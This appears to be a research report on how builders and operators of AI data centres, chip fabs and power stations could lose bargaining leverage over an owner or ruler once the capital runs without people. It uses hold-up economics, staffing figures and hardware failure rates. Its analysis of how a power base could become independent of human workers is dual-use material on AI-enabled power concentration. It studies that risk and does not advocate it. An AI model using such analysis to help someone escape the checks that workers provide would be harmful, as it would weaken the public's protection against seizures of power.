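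Grout also finds that a union can have so much bargaining power that it ends up worse off. Suppose the operators could take 60% of the yield once the plant was running. The owner would get the other 40% and just break even. If the operators could take 61%, the owner would not build the plant, and they would have nothing to run. Operators who could take more than 60% would do better if they could commit to demanding less.

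Hold-up may do less harm when the owner builds in stages. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, study bargaining in which the owner can still invest after talks fail. Suppose the plant is finished, and spending another 40 would raise its yield from 100 to 160. With only one round of talks, the owner would not upgrade, because half the extra 60 is less than the upgrade costs. But if talks are likely to continue and the owner delays, the operators will ask for more than half of 100, because they can refuse a poor offer, wait for the upgrade and then get half of 160. With these numbers, the owner does better to upgrade at once if there is at least an even chance of another round after a failure.

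However, the operators still take 80 of the 160 from a finished upgrade. And if the original plant yielded only 70, the owner would still lose 5 by building it, no matter how long the talks went on. Building in stages helps with the decision to add more, but an owner who would lose on the whole project needs some other protection.

### Why the owner would automate operation

Automation is one way to protect the owner from hold-up, where operators demand more once the plant is built. If machines could run the plant at no extra cost, the owner would keep 60 instead of the 10 left after that bargaining, so the owner would pay up to 50 to automate. If the operators could make a binding promise to accept 30, automation would be worth only 30. The other 20 is what the owner would pay to avoid the hold-up, even if the machines did the job no better than people.

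Machines can reduce the operators' leverage before they are good enough to replace them. Suppose robots could run the plant badly, for a yield of 60. The operators would then add only 40, and could win 20 instead of 50, even if the owner never switched the robots on. Klein and colleagues similarly point out that a publisher may buy standby equipment to guard against hold-up, even though it would otherwise be a waste of money.

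They also explain why owners have had particular trouble protecting themselves against workers. A firm that fears hold-up by a supplier can buy the supplier, as General Motors did with Fisher, but the law forbids it to buy people. The peach farmer could instead have relatives do the picking, ask the union to post a bond that it would lose by striking at harvest time, or pay the union a little extra each year so that it has a good reputation to protect. With robots, an owner could use the simpler solution and buy a machine that does an operator's work.

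A manufacturer can keep leverage over the owner of its robots if it has to supply spare parts or approve software updates. It can claim to find a fault when the owner most needs the robots, and charge a lot to fix it. The owner then depends on one company that can stop everything, instead of many operators who might find it hard to organise. An owner who wants independence needs robots that can run without their manufacturer as well as without operators.

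Automation also divides the workers. Suppose the plant needs both builders and human operators, and everyone expects the operators to take 50 once it is running. The plant is then worth only 50 to the owner, or 10 after materials, and builders who bargain beforehand can win half of that, or 5. If machines will run the plant, 60 is left after materials and the builders can win 30. Builders who care only about their pay would welcome a plant that needs no operators, even though it would weaken the operators, the only group that could still put pressure on the owner after the builders had gone.

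All this assumes the owner wants income. For a ruler, the 100 may stand for staying in power, and a walkout by the people who run the weapons or surveillance systems could remove the ruler within days. Such a ruler may accept robots that cost more and work worse than people, which no ordinary company would buy. The peach farmer can stop planting as a last resort, but a ruler may not have an equivalent option, because a ruler who stops running the army may lose the country.

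### The argument in five premises

The bargaining example suggests how the loss of leverage that Forethought's report on coups describes for soldiers and officials could reach builders and engineers too, even though the power base could not exist without them. They will lose their leverage soon after they finish the capital if:

1. The owner needs few or no people to operate it.
2. It lasts long enough for the owner's purposes.
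3. The owner no longer needs the engineers' knowledge.
4. Machines can replace and expand it, or the owner has no need to expand it.
5. The builders have not already turned their leverage into something lasting.

If the owner does need operators, finishing the plant gives them more leverage, but it does not help the builders unless the two groups act together. The number of operators also matters, because an owner can make fifty people rich but, if a million are needed, has to offer terms that a large part of the population will accept.

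Each worker can have little power even when many are needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee agrees that AI may one day run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it directs. Their work would be essential, but if the AI had all the expertise, the owner could replace any of them with almost anybody else. Their leverage would then depend on whether very large numbers of them could refuse at once.

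If the capital wears out before machines can replace it, workers can bargain again as the need for replacements approaches. These workers may not be the original builders, and a government that knows the date in advance can prepare by stockpiling parts or training a more obedient workforce. If robots will be able to make replacements in five years, for example, the owner only needs equipment that lasts six years.

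Engineers could keep their leverage after construction crews lose theirs. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks it might take decades to restart the fabs, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that workers have it but nobody has written it down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that sufficiently capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If Lee is right, a fairly small number of experts would keep a strong position. They could organise more easily than a million labourers, but an owner could also buy them off more easily.

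If the owner has to expand and machines cannot do the work, builders have leverage over the next plant. In the example, they could win 30 by bargaining over a second plant that yielded another 100. But an owner with no serious rival can put off expansion for years, while one in an arms race may have to agree to almost anything. The prospect of future contracts might also protect builders on every plant except the last, since an owner who cheats them on one plant may struggle to hire them for the next.

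The builders may also have used their leverage before construction ended. An agreement on high wages during construction would not be enough, because it ends with the work. They would need something the owner could not take back afterwards, so a promise that no court will enforce would not be enough either. Foreign mining companies have faced the same problem. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal expect a company that foresees the hold-up to try to influence the host country's politics by whatever means it has, since a sympathetic government is worth more to it than a generous contract. Kennecott's allies could still help it after its mines were built. Builders of an automated power base would similarly need to gain some control over it before they finish, while the owner still has something to lose by refusing.

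## How many people build data centres, fabs and power stations, and how many run them

The first premise is that the owner needs few or no people to operate the finished capital. This holds fairly well for data centres and gas power stations, at least in headcount, but fabs employ thousands of workers for as long as they make chips.

### Data centres

Meta is building a data centre in El Paso, Texas, that will draw up to 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company expects more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and more than 300 operating jobs once the site is complete, according to a March 2026 update to its *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025).

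Amazon's three planned campuses in northwest Louisiana would have far fewer builders for each operator, with up to 2,250 construction jobs and up to 750 permanent ones, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*. Two other Meta sites have ratios in between. One is Hyperion, a 5 GW site described in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The other is a data centre already running in Papillion, Nebraska, for which figures were published with an excerpt from Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*.

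| Site | Construction jobs | Operating jobs | Builders per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso | over 4,000 at peak | over 300 | 13 |
| Meta, Hyperion | 7,500 at peak | about 1,000 | 7.5 |
| Meta, Papillion | over 1,300 at peak | over 300 | 4 |
| Amazon, three Louisiana campuses | up to 2,250 | up to 750 | 3 |

The companies may not be counting the same thing. Meta's 4,000 is the expected peak at El Paso, but STACK Infrastructure, the developer of Amazon's campuses, did not describe its figure as a peak. If that figure is closer to an average, the peak could be much higher. El Paso had about 2,300 workers on site when Connect CRE's *Meta, BlackRock Pick El Paso for $14B Data Center* appeared, little more than half its expected peak.

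The number of builders per operator also depends on the construction schedule. A crew can build one campus after another, but each campus needs its own guards and technicians from the day it opens, so an owner who builds three campuses in turn will have fewer builders per operator than one who builds them all at once. Hyperion has five times El Paso's capacity but less than twice its peak workforce, probably because Meta is building it more slowly. El Paso should come online in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026), while KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports that Meta expects to reach 1,000 permanent jobs at Hyperion only by 2036.

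Amazon's campuses involve 125 builders and 42 operators per billion dollars of spending. El Paso has about 400 builders and 30 operators per billion if the site costs $10 billion, or 286 and 21 if it costs the $14 billion that Connect CRE reports. On either estimate, El Paso's larger number of builders per billion accounts for more than half of the difference between the two ratios of builders to operators.

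Bigger sites also seem to need fewer operators for their size. When Meta raised its planned investment in El Paso from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion, the expected operating staff rose only from about 100 to about 300. Hyperion would have 200 operators per gigawatt, compared with 300 at El Paso.

All these figures come from companies that want local approval and so have a reason to promise jobs. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, is an independent check. It compares places that got a large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it, which matters because counties with data centres were already growing faster than others before the centres arrived. In the decade after the first large one opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, while wages did not change.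 In a typical county this amounted to roughly 100 to 200 jobs.

Their data run from 2003 to 2024, so most of the sites were probably smaller than the one in El Paso. The estimate should include contractors who work locally in those two industries but would miss anyone who monitors the machines from another state. Construction has a larger effect while it lasts. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* finds that growth in data centres raises both construction employment and total employment. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* cites industry figures showing that the economic benefits of a typical large data centre fall substantially after construction.

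The people who stay mostly look after the building's power, cooling and network connections, or guard it. Amazon (2026) lists electricians, heating and cooling technicians, network specialists, project engineers, operations managers and security specialists. Some of these trades also built the site.

### Fabs

The American memory-chip maker Micron plans to build four fabs in Clay, New York. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025), about 4,200 construction workers would be on site each day during a peak of roughly six months for each fab. Each fab would then need at least 2,000 manufacturing employees. At full production in 2045, 9,005 people would work on the campus, more than twice the peak construction workforce.

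A fab needs so many people partly because it runs day and night. Micron plans five shifts, with one working ordinary weekday hours and the other four taking turns on overlapping shifts of eleven and a half hours. If a fab divided 2,000 employees equally among five such shifts, only about 400 would be at work at three in the morning.

The combined number of construction workers and operators on the site would peak at 12,436 in 2041. After that, about 300 of the builders would stay indefinitely to prepare the fabs for each new generation of chips. The owner could do without most of them only if it were content with its existing chips and not competing with other chipmakers.

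The final impact statement, published in November 2025, kept the estimates of 4,200 builders a day at the peak and more than 9,000 permanent jobs, according to ConstructConnect's *Micron Technology Delays Megafab Construction in Clay, NY* (2025). The first fab is now due to open two to three years later than previously planned. Across all of Micron's planned US projects, NIST, the US standards agency, expects 13,000 manufacturing and facility jobs and 10,500 construction jobs over twenty years.

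TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employed 3,000 people at its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). The company expected to need 6,000 once it had three fabs there. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that TSMC is expected to employ 12,000 people directly when six fabs and related facilities are running. It also reports TSMC's estimate that a $100 billion expansion would create 40,000 construction jobs over four years. That figure may include everyone hired at any point in those years, so we can't compare it directly with Micron's daily peak.

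Someone who owns only data centres doesn't need these people day to day, but someone whose power base includes the fab has to stay on good terms with thousands of employees.

### Power stations

The gas plants have the fewest operators. Entergy Louisiana, an electricity company, is building three gas-fired units totalling 2,260 megawatts (MW) to supply Hyperion and other customers. BIC Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana to power Meta's data center in Louisiana* reports 1,500 to 1,800 construction jobs and 44 permanent jobs for the units. Building the substations and power lines takes another 3,500 to 5,000 workers.

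Meta has since agreed to fund seven new gas plants for Hyperion's expansion. Even if each needed as many people as the three earlier units combined, they would add only 308 to the 1,000 who will run the data centre.

Nuclear plants have much larger crews. Building two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia employed 9,000 workers at its peak and created 800 permanent jobs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The two reactors produce about as much power as Entergy's three gas units, with eighteen times as many people running them. According to GPB's *Vogtle Power Plant Employs Thousands*, the roughly 900 people who ran the plant while the new reactors were being built included engineers, mechanics, control-room operators, laboratory technicians and security officers, who watched over it 24 hours a day.

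The new reactors can shut down safely without outside power or human help. This protects people nearby if the staff leave, but the reactor then stops supplying the data centre.

Solar power needs more builders than gas for the same capacity. MyNewsLA reported that a proposed 500 MW solar farm in the California desert would have created an estimated 1,145 jobs at the peak of construction, or 2.3 per megawatt, compared with less than one for the gas units. Solar panels also produce nothing at night. But they burn no fuel and have few moving parts, so they need little daily attention. An owner worried about walkouts might therefore accept the extra construction.

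Besides the people in the 44 permanent jobs at Entergy's units, the owner also depends on those who drill for gas, maintain pipelines and balance supply and demand on the grid. Automating the gas plant's control room would leave the owner dependent on all of these outside workers. Most of them would no longer be needed if the data centre instead ran on a solar farm with batteries on its own land.

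### Averaging builders over the life of a site

Peak construction figures make builders look far more important than operators, but builders leave after a few years and operators stay for decades. To compare them, we can spread the construction work over the life of the site:

builders per year of service = average number of builders × years of construction / years of service

Suppose the El Paso site takes an average of 2,500 workers two years to build and then runs for twenty years. Construction would take 5,000 worker-years, or 250 for each year of operation, which is close to the 300 or so people who will operate the site.

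Only the operating staff number comes from Meta. The average of 2,500 builders is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the site had 2,300 at one point and the expected peak is 4,000. Two years of construction may be too short, since work began in October 2025 and the site should open in 2028. Three years would raise the answer to 375.

The labour model in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, assumes that each megawatt of data-centre capacity takes about five worker-years to build. That also gives 5,000 worker-years for El Paso.

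The same calculation gives very different results for other assets. In the table below, the average number of builders, the construction time and the service life are assumptions, while the operating staff numbers come from the sources above.

| Asset | Assumed construction | Assumed service life | Builders per year of service | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso data centre | 2,500 people for 2 years | 20 years | 250 | over 300 |
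| One Micron fab | 2,500 people for 2.5 years | 20 years | 313 | at least 2,000 |
| Entergy's three gas units | 1,000 people for 3 years | 30 years | 100 | 44 |
| Vogtle's two new reactors | 5,000 people for 10 years | 60 years | 833 | 800 |

Running the gas units for thirty years takes less work than building them, while running the fab takes about six times as much work as building it. CSIS assumes that building any kind of power station takes six worker-years per megawatt. At that rate, Entergy's units would take 13,560 worker-years, so even 1,800 people would need seven and a half years to build them. The figure probably overstates the labour needed to build gas plants and greatly understates it for nuclear ones.

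An owner with a single data centre can go twenty years without needing builders again. But an owner who has twenty sites like El Paso and replaces one every year needs 5,000 builders at all times, along with about 6,000 operators. The builders still have less immediate leverage than the operators, since the owner could put off replacing a site for a year but has to keep every site cooled. The owner will need fewer builders if it can keep the old buildings and replace only the equipment inside.

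### Shortages of skilled builders

The United States is adding sites much faster than it is replacing them. CSIS estimated that AI construction would require 63,000 more skilled workers by 2030, beyond normal growth, if investment soon dropped off, and 140,000 if the boom continued. Goldman Sachs has since put construction employment tied to data centres at 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Goldman's estimate also covers jobs outside the skilled trades, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the boom has clearly not faded as CSIS's lowest scenario assumed.

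Owners cannot train builders quickly. Electricians and cooling technicians usually spend four to five years as apprentices. CSIS puts the electrical work for an AI data centre at about 1,800 hours per megawatt, which means 900 electricians working for a year on a site the size of the one in El Paso. Training more electricians requires instructors, who may earn $50,000 to $70,000 but could make $80,000 to $120,000 as electricians with data-centre experience. Many experienced workers are also close to retirement.

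Construction workers are already gaining from the shortage. Data-centre projects are driving up wages in the skilled trades (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 2026), and contractors are offering extra benefits on and off the site (Obando, *'It's about taking care of people'*, 2026). The shortage can also delay projects. Construction Dive reports that the county executive in Clay blamed labour shortages and longer construction times for the delay to Micron's first fab. Micron cited only the industry's experience of building new fabs in the United States.

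Labour is a small part of a data centre's cost, while an idle site can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose El Paso has cost $14 billion and is nearly finished, that financing costs 8% a year, and that 2,500 builders cost $150,000 each per year. A month's delay would cost the owner about $93 million in financing alone, compared with $31 million for a month's wages. The owner would therefore save money by tripling everyone's pay for a month if that prevented a month's delay. Delay would cost even more if accelerators were sitting unused until the building was ready.

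This confirms that builders can have great leverage shortly before they finish a project. But nothing in these reports suggests that they are using it to influence what the data centres are used for. Their higher wages and better benefits also depend on a boom that could end before today's apprentices finish training.

### Why headcount is a poor guide to leverage

The earlier formula for the cost of a walkout doesn't include the number of staff. Suppose a data centre earns $10 million a day and stops as soon as its 40 cooling technicians leave. If contractors can take over in three days, the owner loses $30 million. If finding and training replacements for the same 40 people takes a hundred days, the owner loses $1 billion.

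Some workers at TSMC's Arizona fabs would be much easier to replace than others. TSMC trains technicians for free and does not require a college degree. Axios reports that future recruits may include people straight out of high school and food-service workers who had never considered a job in technology. Yet about half of the Arizona employees came from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *50 percent of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan*. TSMC brought experienced people from Taiwan even though it already had a working process. It expects the American share to grow, which suggests that new people can learn the work when experienced colleagues are there to teach them. If only the new technicians walked out, TSMC could probably replace them within months, but if the experienced staff left too, it would also lose the people who teach new hires.

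Data centres may be easier to restaff. They also face an acute shortage of skilled workers (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*), but the recruitment firm Kelly Services suggests hiring from telecommunications and grid operations, whose workers already have some of the necessary skills. Employers would still have to persuade those workers to move.

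Builders could also replace operators. An owner with another site under construction already employs far more electricians than a finished data centre needs, and some of them could probably learn to run it. This would weaken the operators' position unless the electricians refused to replace them, and a union with members in both groups could organise that refusal. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers aims to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade for AI data centres, so it might come to represent many of the people who build and maintain them.

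An owner can buy the loyalty of a small workforce more easily than that of a large one. Paying all 44 people at Entergy's gas units $1 million a year each would cost $44 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $50 billion that Meta is spending on Hyperion. The same offer to everyone on Micron's campus would cost about $9 billion a year. A ruler could also house and guard 44 people much more easily than 9,000.

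### Robots in data centres and fabs

Fabs are already highly automated. Machines process the wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which chips are made, and in modern fabs automated carriers move the wafers between machines. Micron's plans for Clay include an off-site warehouse for spare equipment, including robots. Micron still plans for more than 2,000 people per fab, because people have to maintain the machines, deal with faults and keep the water, chemicals and air clean enough for production.

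TSMC is turning to robotics and AI partly because it cannot find enough workers, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. Automation has so far reduced the number of workers TSMC needs to add as it expands, but its workforce is still growing, and the article projects more than 100,000 employees by the end of 2026.

In data centres, software does much of the routine monitoring and can move work off a failed computer without anybody touching it. Physical repairs still require people. Amazon plans to hire electricians and cooling technicians for campuses it announced in 2026, and Meta expects to employ 1,000 people at Hyperion in 2036. These plans are weak evidence of how much work robots will do, since a company seeking local support has no reason to say which jobs it hopes to automate. But they show that neither company's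 investment depends on robots running these sites.

Partial automation could shrink the crew without making the owner independent of it. If robots took over 250 of El Paso's 300 jobs, but the remaining 50 people were the only ones who could repair the cooling system, those 50 could still shut the site down. The owner would gain more independence by automating the few tasks that the site can't run without, even if 250 guards, cleaners and office staff kept their jobs.

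## How long chips, machines and stockpiles last without people

Even if a data centre needed no staff, its owner would need chipmakers again once its chips wore out. The argument's second premise is that the capital lasts long enough for the owner's purposes. Published failure rates for accelerators range from under 1% to more than 40% a year, mainly because researchers count different events as failures.

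### Interruptions and dead chips

Most of these figures concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. Companies train large models on thousands of GPUs linked so tightly that one fault can stop them all, so operators record every interruption. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of them. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two other Meta clusters for 11 months. They found 6.50 failures a day per 1,000 servers in one and 2.34 in the other, although both had the same design. Heavier workloads in the first cluster may explain the difference.

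Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. It also cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. The table converts all these counts to a common yearly rate, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | GPUs | Period | Interruptions per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
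| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,000 | 11 months | 30 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,000 | 11 months | 11 |
| Meta, Llama 3 training | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 17 |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | about 32,000 | about 74 days | 10 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | 55 days | 22 |

The 74 days is an estimate from the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list.

Few of these interruptions mean that a GPU has permanently failed. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, a repair or a new part. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarts could resolve 73%. Many of the remaining faults don't destroy the chip either. Lablup's operators reboot a server that has lost contact with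 one of its GPUs, and reset a GPU when its link to the others fails.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months. Fewer than 1 in 200 were explicit GPU memory errors or missing GPUs. More than a third were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and these can come from bad code or bad hardware.

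*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of dead parts. The team bought 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU released in 2018, and ran them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents, or 45 per 100 GPUs. Resets fixed 50 of these, and the other eight required new parts: five CPUs (the general-purpose processors that manage each server), two network cards and one GPU. Less than 1% of the GPUs died, but the team had stress-tested them and discarded weak ones, so an unsorted batch would probably do worse. CPUs failed at a higher rate, with five replacements across 32 sockets, so a stockpile of GPUs would need spare CPUs too.

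A few bad chips can also produce most of the errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A group of 848 GPUs logged 63,253 errors. More than 38,000 of these were of a single type, and 99% of those came from one GPU.

The data for Titan, an American supercomputer, cover a longer period of more than six years (*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, 2025). *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that 1,127 of Titan's 19,319 GPUs lost contact with their servers and another 3,093 had serious memory errors. About 22% of the GPUs therefore failed at least once in that time, or roughly 4% a year, though some would have worked again after a reset.

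Press reports often put the GPU failure rate at 9% a year. The data scientist David Bader gives that figure in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), along with 5% for CPUs, and Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes it to Meta's Llama study. At 9% a year, 16,384 GPUs would have about 218 failures in 54 days, roughly half the number of interruptions Meta recorded. The 9% figure is therefore probably based on the interruptions Meta blamed on GPUs, some of which a reset fixed. Some operators report much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many faults needing repair by the vendor.

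Even a fault that needs only a reset can persist if nobody is watching. One memory error on Delta lasted 17 days because no monitor triggered a reset. Software can do much of this work. Lablup's automatic retries resumed training in 4 of 12 sequences of attempts, a better rate than its staff achieved by hand. Silent errors, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without warning, are harder to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to just seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Without those investigations, the owner would still have all the chips but could not trust their output.

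### Physical life and economic life

Investors argue about how long a chip is profitable to run (its economic life), rather than how long it lasts before breaking beyond repair (its physical life). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives the example of an H100, a 2022 GPU, that still works but is worth almost nothing because its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. Fortune (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue fails to cover its purchase price and the cost of capital as well as its running costs.

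Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. Its evidence on wear comes from an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used GPUs would last three years at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that remark to an anonymous investor's tweet, which probably quoted a paid interview. Goedecke counters that Google has said some of its AI chips were still running at full use after eight years, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020.

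Goedecke has the better evidence on how long chips physically last, although newer chips draw more power and may wear out sooner. Kshirsagar's stronger argument is about obsolescence. He notes that Nvidia's GB200 answers queries four to five times as fast as an H100, so a company with limited electricity may want to replace chips that still work.

Accounting estimates of how long servers last also differ. Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025 because AI technology was changing faster, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to 5.5 years, according to Hudson Labs. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic and that using this figure would cut the big cloud companies' reported profits by more than $176 billion, The National Law Review reports.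 Nvidia replies that its customers' experience supports four to six years.

A V100 chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its market value. Its price fell from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 in March 2026, yet only one of Cao and colleagues' V100s failed in a year. A ruler cut off from the chip market has no newer chip to buy, so a chip's physical life matters more than its price. However, old chips need far more electricity. When Cao and colleagues ran a large language model on their cluster, its carbon footprint was about 41 times that of current hardware for the same output, mostly because of its power use. An owner with plenty of solar panels could accept that, but one with a fixed power supply would get much less computing.

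### Measured rates in the endurance formula

The earlier example assumed that an owner of 100,000 accelerators who needs 40,000 loses 20% a year. At the measured rate of about 4.1% a year from Titan, the owner would have enough for 22 years, and at the 9% measured from Llama 3, for 10 years.

Both assume that somebody or something resets the chips that can recover. If every interruption instead permanently removed a server and its GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day would mean a loss rate of 84% a year, and the owner would fall below 40,000 accelerators after 13 months. Software that can restart and reset machines may therefore extend how long the chips last by more than a large stockpile would.

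Competition matters even more. If the owner's requirement grows at a rate g, endurance becomes

T = ln(K0/Kmin) / (d + g)

because the falling stock meets a rising requirement. For a requirement that doubles every year, g is 0.69.

| Annual loss rate | Endurance if the need stays fixed | Endurance if the need doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (Titan) | 22 years | 15 months |
| 9% (Llama 3) | 10 years | 14 months |
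| 84% (every interruption costs a server) | 13 months | 7 months |

Doubling the life of its chips gains an owner only about a month in a fast arms race, but twelve years if it has no rival.

The long figures are probably too optimistic, because machines fail more often as they age. Nobody has run a large GPU cluster for 22 years. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a study of Google's hard drives in which 1.7% failed in their first year and more than 8.6% in their third. If accelerators start with a 4% annual failure rate that rises by two percentage points every year, their endurance drops from about 23 years to less than 8.

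### Project Natick

Microsoft has tested a data centre that nobody could enter. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team filled a steel tube containing 864 servers with dry nitrogen, sank it to a depth of 117 feet off Scotland's Orkney Islands and ran it remotely for two years. When servers failed, the team took them offline. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group that the company ran on land.

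That ratio is based on very few failures, so chance could easily account for much of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 servers failed at sea (0.7%) and eight of 135 on land (5.9%). TechRadar gives eight failures at sea, but six fits the one-eighth figure better. A rough 95% interval puts the failure rate on land at 3 to 24 times the rate at sea.

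The team suspected that parts failed less often because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into them. If the absence of people did help, technicians cause some of the failures they fix, and a walkout would slightly lower the failure rate of the machines left running. The experiment cannot separate either effect from that of the sea's steady cold. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that the two set-ups differed too much for a fair comparison. An owner might get the same benefit from a sealed, nitrogen-filled hall on land.

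Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without repair. It did not test dense racks of modern accelerators, which run much hotter, or hardware near the end of its life. At Natick's loss rate of 0.35% a year, the formula gives an endurance of 260 years, but two years of data are too little to support that figure. The tube also drew its electricity from Orkney's grid, which still had people working on it, and a crew needed a barge and winches to bring the tube up. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a data centre about every five years.

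### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre would be even harder for technicians to reach. Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory modelled a small one in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), assuming 1 megawatt of computing in about 200 replaceable cartridges, plus a 10% reserve. Robots would carry out 393 to 419 operations a year, and rockets would bring 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of supplies. These figures depend on assumed failure rates, since nobody has operated such a station.

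More than four-fifths of those operations are planned replacements, many meant to keep the hardware up to date. An owner who had lost access to rockets could skip many of these replacements, leaving the robots about 70 repairs a year. But Turyshev plans for a store of spares that lasts the six months between deliveries. After that, the robots could still take parts from dead cartridges, while the station's output gradually fell. The owner would still depend on launch crews and chipmakers, even with robots in place of technicians.

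A large station might need people as well as robots. Turyshev expects occasional human visits to become worthwhile at tens of megawatts, and permanent staff at several hundred megawatts or more. Scaling his supply figures up to El Paso's 1 gigawatt gives 5,300 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

### What would stop a fab

A fab can't keep running unattended the way a data centre can. A wafer spends about three months passing through hundreds of steps, and production stops if any essential step stops. The table gives rough estimates of how long a fab with ordinary stocks could keep producing if it lost one input while everything else continued.

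| What the fab loses | Time until production stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or ultrapure water | Seconds to hours | Backup power protects people and equipment but rarely runs the whole fab |
| Nitrogen | Hours to days | Tools use it constantly, and tanks hold only a small reserve |
| Helium and other delivered gases | Weeks | Liquid helium slowly boils away in storage |
| Photoresists | Weeks to months | Many expire within a year, even in a refrigerator |
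| Polishing pads, seals and other wearing parts | Weeks | Some last only days in use, so the fab soon empties its stores |
| Calibration | Days to weeks | Tools drift until most of the chips are faulty |
| Visits by toolmakers' engineers | Weeks to months | Tools break one by one until none is left for some step |

Photoresists are light-sensitive liquids that transfer the circuit pattern to the wafer. Each layer of the pattern has to line up with the one below to within a few millionths of a millimetre, so the machines need precise calibration. Poorly calibrated machines would keep running and using up wafers and chemicals, but fewer and fewer of the fab's chips would work.

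Restarting a chip fab is slow even with all its workers present. In February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm, and the fab took more than a month to recover.

Toolmakers' engineers may be less essential than the table suggests. In October 2022, after the United States tightened its export controls, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. YMTC kept making chips, which shows that a fab can survive losing one group of outsiders. But it still had its own staff and could buy from suppliers in other countries, so its experience doesn't show that a fab can run alone.

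An owner could not rely on a stockpile for everything a fab uses. Wafers and many metal parts keep for years, but photoresists expire, so the owner would also need a chemical plant, which has suppliers of its own. Every item in the stockpile would also have to last. If a fab needed 200 different supplies and each independently had a 99% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all of them would last would be only 13%.

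### Power stations and grids

A gas power station usually stores little or no fuel, so it stops soon after its pipeline supply does. If the gas keeps flowing, it can run much longer. Operators typically open a large gas turbine for a major inspection after about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running. They could postpone the inspection, but a blade might then break and wreck the whole turbine.

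Nuclear fuel lasts longer than a coal pile. Most large reactors run for eighteen months to two years between refuellings, but each refuelling requires hundreds of extra workers. The owner knows in advance when these workers will have leverage.

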